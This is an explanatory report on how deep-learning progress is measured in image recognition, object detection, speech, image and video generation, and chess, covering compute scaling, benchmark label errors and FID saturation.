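Thompson and colleagues concluded that the cost of compute would soon limit deep learning. The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%, and they projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to spend this much, and used the figure to show how much more efficient methods or chips would have to become. Part of the projected increase may come from the benchmark, since wrong labels make an error of 5% hard to reach with any amount of compute. For object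 detection, in which a network must also locate the objects in a picture, they estimated a power-law exponent of around 50, which would mean that halving the error takes a quadrillion times as much compute. This estimate is probably unreliable because it comes from fitting a power law to a narrow range of scores.

### Why exponential inputs buy slow gains

Suppose developers multiply their compute by $g$ each year, while better methods divide the compute requirement by $a$. Effective compute then grows by a factor of $ga$. If halving the error takes $2^k$ times the effective compute, the error halves every

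$$T_{\text{error}} = \frac{k}{\log_2(ga)} \text{ years}$$

A nine-month halving time makes $a$ about 2.5. With the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the largest training runs, effective compute grows tenfold a year. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives similar figures for today's most compute-intensive models, with compute growing about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold.)

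| Exponent $k$ | Compute per halving of the error | Years per halving, methods alone | Years per halving, methods and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical best) | 16 times | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 (ImageNet, per pass) | 512 times | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| 14 (ImageNet, training hardware) | about 16,000 times | 10.6 | 4.2 |

With an exponent of 9 and effective compute growing tenfold every year, the error falls by about 23% a year. A classifier that is right 90% of the time gains 2.3 percentage points in the first year, 1.8 in the second and less each year after that. If budgets stopped growing, the error would still fall exponentially but would take nearly seven years to halve.

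Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives 4 × 10²¹ for ViT-Huge/14, a network published in 2021 with 89% accuracy on ImageNet, or 8,500 times as much. If better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, they contributed a further factor of about 4,100 over those nine years, so effective compute grew 35-million-fold. The error fell 3.4-fold, from 37% to 11%. With an exponent of 9, meaning that error falls as the ninth root of effective compute, it would have fallen nearly sevenfold. Wrong labels and a shortage of data could explain the difference.

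Some scores improve even less with more compute. In their later paper, which also covered chess and Go, Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute added 6.7 points to a protein-structure score that runs from 0 to 100, and cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree.

### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small network as for a large one. The best test of this assumption used language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks using the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

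Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes that help more as the computing budget grows: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between network size and training data. Their largest networks had only 29 million weights, so this is a long extrapolation, and the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the progress came from larger budgets making a few ideas more useful, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas.

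The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency seems to grow at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all have the same added improvement. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so relative to those the growth rate is zero.

Something similar probably happens in vision. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a miniature vision Transformer did poorly with only the compute of a 1989 network, although large ones are among the best image classifiers. The 44-fold figure, which applies at AlexNet's modest scale, may therefore understate the gains for large networks, and efficiency gains could slow if budgets stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which better methods bring no benefit until developers have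 enough compute to exploit them.

### Efficiency since 2022

The yearly series for vision ends in 2022. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency growth, and the only one from outside language is still Erdil and Besiroglu's. *GATE* also uses their figure for vision.

The AlgoPerf benchmark could in principle supply a new series of measurements. It fixes target scores for image classification, speech recognition, medical scans and molecules, and times how long different training algorithms take to reach them. But it also fixes the network designs, so it would miss gains from better designs, such as those between AlexNet and EfficientNet. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) lists the benchmark's current targets, but they don't show a yearly trend.

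Image generation seems to have kept getting more efficient. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports beating earlier generators with over 40 times less compute, and *MPDiT* (2026) reports a competitive generator that needed 8.8% of the training compute of DiT, an older design, or about 11 times less. Each paper compares its new method with only a few older ones, so the results show large savings but not a yearly rate. The size of the saving also depends on which models are compared, and the later paper reports the smaller one.

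Large reductions may still be possible. *GATE* roughly estimates the smallest network that could tell ImageNet's categories apart, and concludes that ViT-Huge/14 might have needed about ten billion times less compute. If the compute needed halved every nine months, a reduction that large would take about 25 years. Hernandez and Brown suggested that efficiency gains of only about twofold every five years would be a simple sign that progress had slowed. To check for this, someone would have to retrain the best current designs to AlexNet's score, as Hernandez and Brown did in 2020.

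## Recognising images and speech

The best scores on ImageNet have barely risen since 2022. Other measures of image recognition kept improving, so most of that plateau seems to be due to the benchmark itself.

### The ImageNet record from 2012 to 2026

The early gains came mostly from adding layers. AlexNet had eight, while GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, had 22 and a top-5 error of 6.7%. Adding more layers eventually stopped helping because very deep networks were hard to train. ResNet, the 2015 winner, addressed this with residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. The group then only has to learn a correction to its input, and backpropagation has a direct path to the earliest layers. ResNet had 152 layers and an error of 3.57%. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, it was the first network to beat a trained person, who gets about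 5% wrong. SENet, which won in 2017, also learned to strengthen or weaken its features depending on the photograph.

After the contest ended, researchers kept reporting top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 public validation photographs. The table gives some of the main steps. The scores from ResNet-152 to ViT-G/14 come from Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* leaderboard.

| Year | Network | Main change | Top-1 accuracy |
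|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | deep network trained on graphics cards | 63% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | residual connections | 78.6% |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-B7 | depth, width and image size scaled up together | 84.4% |
| 2021 | ViT-H/14 | transformer, about 300 million extra photographs | 88.55% |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | larger transformer, about 3 billion extra photographs | 90.45% |
| 2022 | CoCa | captions as well as labels | 91.0% |
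| 2023 | BASIC-L with Lion | better rule for adjusting the weights | 91.1% |
| 2023 | OmniVec | one network for images, video, sound and text | 92.4% |

The vision transformer (ViT) cuts a photograph into small patches and relates each patch to all the others. It does best with far more photographs than ImageNet contains, so Google trained it first on a huge private collection and then on ImageNet. CoCa added captions from the web to the training data. Google's *Image-Text Pre-training with Contrastive Captioners* (2022) reports that CoCa used less than half as many weights as earlier record holders.

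Progress then nearly stopped. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer search through small programs for a better way to adjust weights during training. The rule it found, Lion, raised the record by 0.1 points. The exception is *OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023), which reported 92.4% for a network that shared its central layers between photographs, video, sound, text and 3D scans. An image-only transformer of similar size reached 89.1%. In April 2026 Codesota still ranked CoCa first, but its list leaves out both 2023 results.

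The error rate was already falling more slowly before 2022. It halved every 3.8 years between AlexNet and ResNet, and every 5.2 years between ResNet and ViT-G/14. However, if 5 percentage points of the error cannot be removed, the rest halved about every 3.1 years in the first period and every 3.2 years in the second, so there was almost no slowdown. Whether image recognition slowed therefore depends on how much of the remaining error can be removed.

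### What the remaining errors are

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined a vision transformer with 3 billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They tested it on 20,000 photographs for which experts had already listed every acceptable category. The network seemed to make 676 mistakes even when any listed category counted as correct, and a panel of five reviewers checked all of them by hand.

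The photograph behind the paper's title shows an unbaked bagel. It is labelled "dough", but the network classified it as "bagel". In another case, the network had classified a yellow car as a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and decided that the network was right.

Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or errors in the original label. Of the 378 real mistakes, 155 (about 40%, or 23% of all the apparent mistakes) were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. Most of the others were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog.

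The panel also reviewed a slightly better network, Greedy Soups, with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%. It made 249 real mistakes, 34% fewer than the first network, although its top-1 error was only 13% lower. This is probably the best evidence that top-1 accuracy no longer reflected much of the progress. Greedy Soups also beat the best human expert on a shared set of 1,000 photographs, by 98.6% to 97.4%, although the human was still slightly ahead on objects rather than organisms.

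Vasudevan and colleagues also found that ImageNet's training set contains exact copies of 797 validation photographs, each with a different label from the original. The first network scored 42.5% on these photographs by the official labels. On the subset with a full list of acceptable categories, it scored 93.4%, counting any category on the list as correct.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues points the same way. Besides training their network on ImageNet's labels, they tested it "zero-shot", which means that it chose the category name that best fitted each photograph without that training. Lion cut the zero-shot error from 14.3% to 11.7%, a fall of 18%, but the error after training on the labels fell by only 2%. (Training on the labels may also have made up for weaknesses in the older method, so the difference is not purely due to a ceiling.)

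### What a perfect labeller would score

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) describes wrong labels, overlapping categories, duplicate photographs and mismatches between the training and test photographs. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), much the same group asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 validation photographs from 625 of the 1,000 categories, listing every ImageNet category they could see in each photograph.

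| Categories in the photograph | Old label | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | correct | 16,177 | 51.8% |
| One | wrong | 1,894 | 6.1% |
| Several | one of them | 10,756 | 34.4% |
| Several | none of them | 1,078 | 3.4% |
| None | wrong | 1,345 | 4.3% |

Suppose that a flawless labeller took the old test and named one category for each photograph. It would match the old label on the 51.8% of photographs with one category and a correct label. On the 34.4% with several categories, it would match only if it happened to choose the same one as the old label. The most it could score is therefore

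$$51.8\% + 34.4\% = 86.2\%$$

If each of those photographs showed exactly two categories and the labeller picked between them at random, it would score only 69%.

EVA-02, the best classifier in the comparison, scored 90.1% on the old labels. A network can beat a flawless labeller only by giving wrong answers that match wrong labels. EVA-02 could learn to match them because it had trained on ImageNet's own labels, which have similar faults. It was right under both the old and new labels on 84.4% of the photographs. On another 5.8%, or about 1,800 photographs, its answer was right under the old labels but wrong under the new ones. That is about 60% of the 2,972 photographs that show an ImageNet category but had the wrong label.

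The true maximum may be somewhat higher than 86.2%. ImageNet has separate categories for "laptop" and "notebook computer", and Kisel and colleagues treat such pairs as interchangeable under both sets of labels, so a labeller who answered "laptop" where the old label was "notebook computer" would get credit. The finding about the 1,800 photographs already allows for these pairs.

The 86% maximum also applies only to the relabelled part of ImageNet, which leaves out most of the wild animals that are hard to tell apart. The new labels are imperfect too. When annotators rechecked photographs where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them, they adopted the model's answer, alone or alongside others, in about half of cases.

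These results suggest that wrong labels don't cause unremovable error if a network can learn to predict them. Almost 14% of the old labels in this sample were wrong, but EVA-02's error was below 10%. At this level, a higher score can come from better vision or from closer imitation of the labellers, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

The new labels raised accuracy most for models that had relied least on the old ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's fell from 90.1% to 90.0%, so the gap nearly halved. On photographs with one category and a wrong old label, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 27%.

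Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still useful for comparing networks whose scores are far apart. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller et al., 2023) sorted the mistakes of 962 networks by type and found that in networks with higher top-1 accuracy, a smaller share of the mistakes were severe. This holds across a wide range of accuracies, but it gives little reason to care about a difference of a tenth of a point between the most accurate networks.

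Building a harder test doesn't necessarily avoid bad labels. ImageNet-Hard consists of photographs that a group of earlier models all got wrong, and choosing photographs this way also selects for bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors were on photographs flagged as mislabelled.

The plateau since 2022 is therefore weak evidence that image recognition has stopped improving. The 2022 networks still made many obvious mistakes, so recognition was not solved. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 of the most persistent mistakes into a separate test. CoCa got 42 right and missed 26, while most networks from AlexNet to ResNet got 10 to 25 right, so recognition had improved on these hard cases too.

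### Finding objects: the COCO record

Object detection had more room to improve. COCO, a 2014 benchmark, consists of everyday scenes containing objects from 80 categories. A detector must draw a box around each object and name it. A box counts as correct if the name is right and it overlaps enough with the annotator's box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

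The detector also gives a confidence score for each box. Accepting boxes with lower scores finds more of the objects but produces more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under a curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). COCO averages AP over all categories and over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so a high score requires very accurate boxes.

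Mask R-CNN reached 39.8 points in 2017. By 2020 the best published score was 51.0, according to *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020). Borji thought detectors had started to level off and asked whether deep learning might have reached its peak. To estimate the room for improvement, Borji gave a good image classifier the annotators' own boxes, so that it only had to name what was inside them. The classifier scored 78.2, far above any detector, and Borji concluded that existing tools could still bring large gains.

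They did. Co-DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached 66.0 in 2023. The distance to Borji's bound had shrunk from about 27 points to 12 in three years, and the record had risen faster than in the three years before. (The comparison is approximate, because the bound and the records come from different sets of COCO photographs.)

The bound of 78.2 is the score that was possible with the classifiers of 2020 if the objects had already been found. Borji's classifier, a ResNet with 152 layers, named only 86.7% of the boxed objects correctly, so a better classifier would raise the bound.

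Borji also tried to work out which kinds of error lower detectors' scores most. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, object that this analysis corrects one kind of error after another, which makes the kinds corrected last look more important. When they swapped the order for Mask R-CNN, the apparent effect of false detections in the background fell sharply. Their own method corrects each kind separately, starting from the detector's original output. Their objection concerns the causes of the shortfall and does not affect the 78.2 estimate.

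COCO's annotations later became a problem too. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) inspected thousands of the masks that outline objects in the images. Many had rough edges, filled in the holes in scissor handles or covered several bananas at once. Some armchairs were labelled twice, as both "chair" and "couch". The corrected validation set contains 40,689 objects, up from 36,781.

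Singh and colleagues then tested fifty existing detectors on the corrected masks, and all fifty scored higher. The best gained 7.7 points, and recent strong models generally gained more than older ones. The ranking also changed, because the old masks had penalised models that drew sharper outlines. The old annotations had therefore hidden some of the recent progress, as ImageNet's labels had.

Even so, COCO's record doesn't show sustained exponential improvement by the working definition. The shortfall from a perfect 100 fell from 60 points in 2017 to 34 in 2023, which is less than one halving. The shortfall from Borji's bound halved about 1.7 times, but that bound isn't firm enough to count as a ceiling.

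### Beyond fixed lists of categories

Much of the work in vision has since moved to tasks that these benchmarks don't cover. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes a shift from tests of recognising what is in a picture to tests of reasoning about why and how. This shift happened as models came to score too highly on each older test for it to reveal their weaknesses.

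In open-vocabulary detection, the user types a word or phrase and the detector looks for matching objects, including kinds that no annotator labelled for it. Grounding DINO, a 2023 detector, scored 52.5 on COCO without training on any COCO photographs. That is slightly above the record of 51.0 that Borji reported three years earlier for a detector trained on COCO. Open-vocabulary detection hardly affects the record, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to find something outside COCO's 80 categories.

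Meta's Segment Anything Model outlines the object a user clicks on or draws a box around. Singh and colleagues used it to redraw the object outlines in COCO's validation set, then inspected the results and found that about 900, or 2.4%, needed further correction. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred the model's outlines to those of another model that scored higher on COCO.

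Networks can also learn useful features without labels. Self-supervised training uses a task that requires only the photographs, such as producing matching descriptions of two crops of the same picture. DINOv3 learned this way. Kisel and colleagues classified each photograph by finding the 11 training photographs with the most similar DINOv3 features and using their labels. This method reached 84.2% accuracy on the old ImageNet labels, close to the 85.3% of EfficientNetV2-XL, which had learned from labels throughout.

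General models that handle both text and images can now do many of these jobs, but their scores depend heavily on the form of the question. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 625 photographs in several ways. When it chose from four answers, with the wrong ones picked at random, it matched the old label 99.6% of the time. When the wrong answers were categories that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one, it scored 90.7%, and when it had to choose from all 1,000 categories, it scored 74.7%. Comparing the 99.6% score with an older network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy would be misleading, because most of the apparent improvement would come from the easier question.

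General models have also had surprising gaps in perception. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model in early 2026 read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Another test, Video-MMMU, measures how much a model learns from an educational video by asking similar questions before and after. Human experts gained 33.1 points, while the best model on the 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o, gained 15.6, and about a third of the models did worse after the video. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models now.

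Models improved quickly on other visual tests. Stanford HAI found that by early 2026 they had reached or approached the human level on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and pictures. A model can evidently answer difficult questions about images and still misread a clock, so a single score for "vision" would hide such differences.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition went through a similar sequence. Its usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut this rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on Switchboard, a standard benchmark made up of telephone conversations between strangers.

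In October 2016 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity, with an error of 5.9%, the same as it had measured for professional transcribers. IBM reached 5.5% in March 2017 but disputed the human figure, because its own transcribers had an error of only 5.1%. Microsoft reached 5.1% that August. The error halved about every 3.2 years from 2011 to 2017. Counting the initial jump, it halved 2.4 times, fewer than the three halvings in the working definition.

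Parity on Switchboard didn't mean parity on speech in general. On CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%, compared with 6.8% for its human transcribers. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 11.3% on the same benchmark, so whether a system reached parity could depend on which transcribers it was compared with.

Harder recordings left more room for progress. In 2022 OpenAI compared its Whisper model, trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web, with an older network, wav2vec 2.0, that had learned to transcribe from audiobooks. On clearly read audiobooks both had an error rate of 2.7%, so that benchmark alone would have shown no progress. On recordings of dinner parties, Whisper's error rate was 25.5% and the older network's was 65.8%. In meetings recorded by a single distant microphone, the rates were 36.4%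 and 67.6%.

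## Generating images and video

Researchers evaluate image generators by comparing a large batch of generated pictures with a large batch of photographs, or by asking people which of two pictures they prefer. They can't mark a generated picture right or wrong as they would a predicted label, because a request for a picture of a dog has many good answers.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the usual batch comparison, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It relies on Inception-v3, an older image classifier, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers describing its features. For the real photographs, researchers calculate the average of each number ($\mu_r$) and a table of how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together ($\Sigma_r$). They do the same for the generated pictures ($\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$) and combine the results:

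$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The first term is large if the generated pictures have the wrong features on average. The second is large if they have the wrong variety, for example because the generator keeps producing the same dog. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the two batches have identical averages and variation.

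The standard test uses 50,000 generated pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, at 256 by 256 pixels, and compares them with ImageNet's training photographs.

### From adversarial networks to diffusion

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) set the early records. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture. Another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from photographs, and each network adjusts in response to the other's successes. The 2017 paper treats training as a game between the two networks and notes that it may never converge.

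Diffusion models learn to remove random noise that the training program has added to photographs. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. Training is steadier than with adversarial networks because there is no opponent and every example has a known answer.

| Year | Generator | Method | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BigGAN-deep | adversarial | 6.95 |
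| 2021 | ADM | diffusion | 3.94 |
| 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | adversarial | 2.30 |
| 2022 | DiT-XL/2 | diffusion, with a transformer | 2.27 |
| 2024 | MAR-H | patch by patch, with diffusion for each patch | 1.56 |
| 2025 | SFD | many-step generator | 1.04 |
| 2026 | GenFirst | many-step generator | 0.97 |

The scores up to 2022 are the developers' own. Yang, Geng and colleagues measured MAR-H's score in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), and Xu and Wang give the last two scores in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (2026).

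Judged by the numbers alone, this series is closer to sustained exponential improvement than any of the records in image recognition. FID halved about every 2.5 years from 2018 to 2022 and every 3.3 years from 2022 to 2026, or 2.8 times in all. (FID is a squared distance, so taking its square root would double these halving times.)

The move to diffusion produced no visible jump in the series. An adversarial network, StyleGAN-XL, still matched the best diffusion models in 2022. A clear jump came earlier, in 2018, when BigGAN cut the best FID on smaller, 128-pixel pictures from 18.65 to 7.4, mainly by using much larger networks and training batches. At the later pace, that improvement would have taken nearly four years. The series also misses the change most people noticed in 2022, when generators could suddenly draw almost anything a user typed, because the ImageNet test covers only the same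 1,000 categories.

### Scoring better than real photographs

Yang and colleagues calculated the FID of 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the generators had not trained on. The photographs scored 1.68, worse than MAR-H and every later generator in the table.

This is possible because FID measures distance from the training photographs. A generator learns from those photographs and can match their statistics more closely than the validation photographs do, which are a separate sample with slightly different averages and variation. A score below 1.68 therefore doesn't mean that the pictures look more real than photographs.

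Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimise FID directly, which showed how misleading the score can be. Such training had seemed impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of pictures, and a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. The team kept running averages of the features of earlier pictures and adjusted the weights using only the current batch. Their best FID was 0.72.

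They also built a broader measure from six networks' features. For each network, it divides the generated pictures' distance from the training photographs by the validation photographs' distance from them. The score is the average of the six ratios, so real photographs score 1. Training one generator, JiT-H, on FID improved its FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but worsened its broader score from 7.66 to 10.18. The best broader score at this picture size was 1.89, which probably overstates that generator's quality because it had trained on three of the six networks' features. When people compared pictures in pairs, they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures.

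FID had halved only twice by the time it reached 1.68, so the part of the series that clearly tracks realism is too short to meet the working definition. Later progress may have been faster than the fall in FID. Between SiT-XL/2 in 2024 and REPA-E in 2025, FID fell from 2.12 to 1.17, while the broader score fell from 8.44 to 3.04. But REPA-E had learned partly from one of the six networks, and two generators are too few to establish a rate.

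Researchers still compete over small differences in FID. In October 2026, *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* reported a score of 1.55 for a generator that works directly on pixels, against 1.61 for a rival. Both scores are better than the one real photographs get, so the difference is poor evidence of which generator's images look more realistic.

### The cost of a picture

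The compute needed to make one picture has fallen much faster than FID. SiT-XL/2 runs its network 500 times per picture, at about 119 billion operations per run. Xu and Wang's generator uses almost the same network but runs it only three times, and it has a better FID of 1.11. It needs about 165 times less compute per picture, which is more than seven halvings in roughly two years.

Researchers first trained a network to imitate a many-step diffusion model's progress from noise to picture, then refined it against a discriminator. Adversarial training is thus in use again, this time to speed up diffusion.

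This source of savings is nearly used up, because a generator has to run its network at least once. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) already reports an FID of 1.29 with a single run. Further savings have to come from networks that need less computation per run, and the same paper's small version, with 133 million weights, scored 1.52. The computation needed has therefore fallen a lot, but it will probably not keep falling at the same pace.

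### Blind human preferences

For text-to-image generators, the main alternative to FID is a blind vote. A website shows two pictures made from the same request, hides which generator made each, and asks the visitor to choose one. It then turns the votes into ratings, usually on a scale like Elo. These ratings reflect qualities that FID does not measure, such as whether the picture fits the request and people like it.

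The ratings are relative, so if every generator improved by the same amount, no rating would change. They show which generator leads today, but they can measure the rate of improvement only if old generators stay in the pool and voters keep the same tastes and make equally hard requests. Voters probably ask for harder things as generators improve. Also, an old generator that loses almost every vote gives little information about how far ahead the leaders are.

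The result also depends on the task. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared a modified version of Google's Nano Banana Pro with the original. People preferred the modified version 53.5% of the time for new pictures (equivalent to a 24-point Elo lead) and 47.8% of the time for edits (a 15-point deficit).

Preference ratings therefore can't settle whether progress is exponential. Comparing generated images with a fixed baseline of real photographs, as Yang and colleagues did, would be more informative if someone repeated it every year. But if people judged only realism, a perfect generator would win half the votes, so this measure would eventually saturate too.

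### Video and the laws of physics

A video generator also has to keep its picture consistent over time. Clip length is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to progress because the length a developer offers depends partly on what it is willing to spend. OpenAI showed minute-long clips from its Sora model in February 2024, whereas Google's Veo 3 made eight-second clips in 2025.

Other tests measure consistency, such as whether the picture flickers or a person's face changes. A clip can pass these tests and still show a ball rolling uphill. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark for this problem. Its makers filmed 66 physical experiments, such as falling dominoes, from three angles. A generator receives a description and either one image or the first three seconds of the film, and has to produce the next five seconds.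 The score measures how closely the generated clip matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much things move. The makers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100% corresponds to how closely the two real films match each other.

| Added or tested | Generator | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sora | one image | 10.0% |
| February 2025 | Runway Gen 3 | one image | 22.8% |
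| February 2025 | VideoPoet | several frames | 29.5% |
| April 2025 | Magi-1 | one image | 30.2% |
| April 2025 | Magi-1 | several frames | 56.0% |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 | one image | 42.8% |
| April 2026 | Sora 2 | one image | 12.7% |

The scores up to April 2025 come from the official leaderboard, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Physics-IQ*. The Sora 2 scores come from *Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit of the benchmark by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), which gives 62.6% as the highest score by mid-2026.

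The shortfall from 100% fell from 70.5 points to 37.4 in under a year and a half, slightly less than one halving. Magi-1 alone accounted for most of that drop, so the record looks more like a single jump than steady exponential improvement. The type of input matters almost as much as the generator, since Magi-1 scored 26 points higher when given several frames.

The audit gives reasons to distrust small differences in scores. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test clips, and irrelevant movement that affected the score in 59. Rewriting the descriptions to suit each generator raised Sora 2's 2026 score from 12.7% to 25.3%, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. All their corrections together substantially changed the ranking of six generators, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third.

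Sora 2's decline is harder to explain. It scored 42.8% in October 2025, 13.5% in December and 12.7% in April 2026, with the same descriptions and scoring. The October figure comes from a single run, but four runs in April differed by only about a point. Whatever the cause, a commercial service can change without a new name, so such scores are hard to compare reliably over time.

### Video generators as general vision systems

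A video generator has to represent objects, space and movement in some form to continue a video convincingly. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Veo 3 could therefore do vision tasks that nobody had trained it for. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, such as to move a red circle through a maze without crossing the walls, and checked the resulting video. They tried 62 tasks 12 times each and took more careful measurements on seven tasks, some of which were among the 62.

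Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. Veo 3 succeeded up to 93% of the time at lining up all the animals in a picture, while Veo 2 did no better than chance. Veo 3's best attempts at outlining objects scored 0.74 out of 1, about the same as Google's image generator Nano Banana. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at detecting edges, compared with 0.90 for a specialist system. It did worse than chance on analogies that involved rotating or reflecting a shape.

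Most of these scores count the best of ten attempts, so a user would need a way to recognise the right one. A language model also rewrites the instructions before they reach Veo, and it probably solved some of the tasks, such as the Sudokus. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

Going from 14% to 78% multiplies the odds of success by about 22. That is a striking gain for half a year, but two generators can't show whether it was one step or part of an exponential trend. Later studies used different tests, so they don't extend the series:

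- In February 2026, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tested Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and others on visual puzzles, and the best fell far short of people.
- Gabeur and colleagues lightly retrained Nano Banana Pro to give its answers as coloured pictures. It scored 69.9 at labelling every pixel in street scenes, compared with 65.2 for the specialist Segment Anything Model 3. Neither had trained on that benchmark, and a specialist that had scored 84.2.
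- Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, compared 20 models on 11 benchmarks without retraining the generators. Specialists were more accurate on familiar kinds of picture, while generators often coped better with unfamiliar ones.

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may have made a longer series possible. It has 300 visual tasks, including 100 for testing that are scored automatically by fixed rules. The researchers had found that AI judges often miscounted objects or missed small details.

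In November 2026, *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer video generators can also learn a task from examples. The researchers asked Gemini Omni 1.1 to scramble a picture's colours by an unfamiliar rule. When the model had only a written description of the rule, its error was no lower than if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one worked example reduced the error in 31 of 32 ways of presenting the task. After that, each doubling of the number of examples cut the error by only about 6%, so halving the error would take over 2,000 times as many examples if the trend held. On some other tasks, extra examples made the results worse because the model mixed up their contents. The model also performed worse than specialist systems and cost $9.64 per minute of video.

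## Playing games

Chess programs have ratings going back to 1984, so chess can show what deep learning added to a trend that was already under way. The records for Go and Atari are shorter.

### Chess before and after neural networks

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against each other at tournament speed and rates them in Elo points. The best program it rated in 1984 had 1631 points, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an essay on how much of the improvement in chess programs came from faster computers. Stockfish 12, the leading program of 2020, had 3549 points in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The top rating therefore rose by about 53 points a year over 36 years. Since a gain of 120 points doubles a program's odds against a fixed opponent, the odds doubled about every 2.3 years.

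Progress was also very regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years. The program Rybka 3 took the lead that year, just as the Association moved some programs to a faster computer, and both changes seem to have raised the ratings.

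Faster computers account for part of the long rise. The essay on hardware tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 program without a neural network, with less and less thinking time to imitate older machines. On a good home computer of 1997, it would have played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue that year. Actual home programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software made as much difference as roughly a decade of better hardware.

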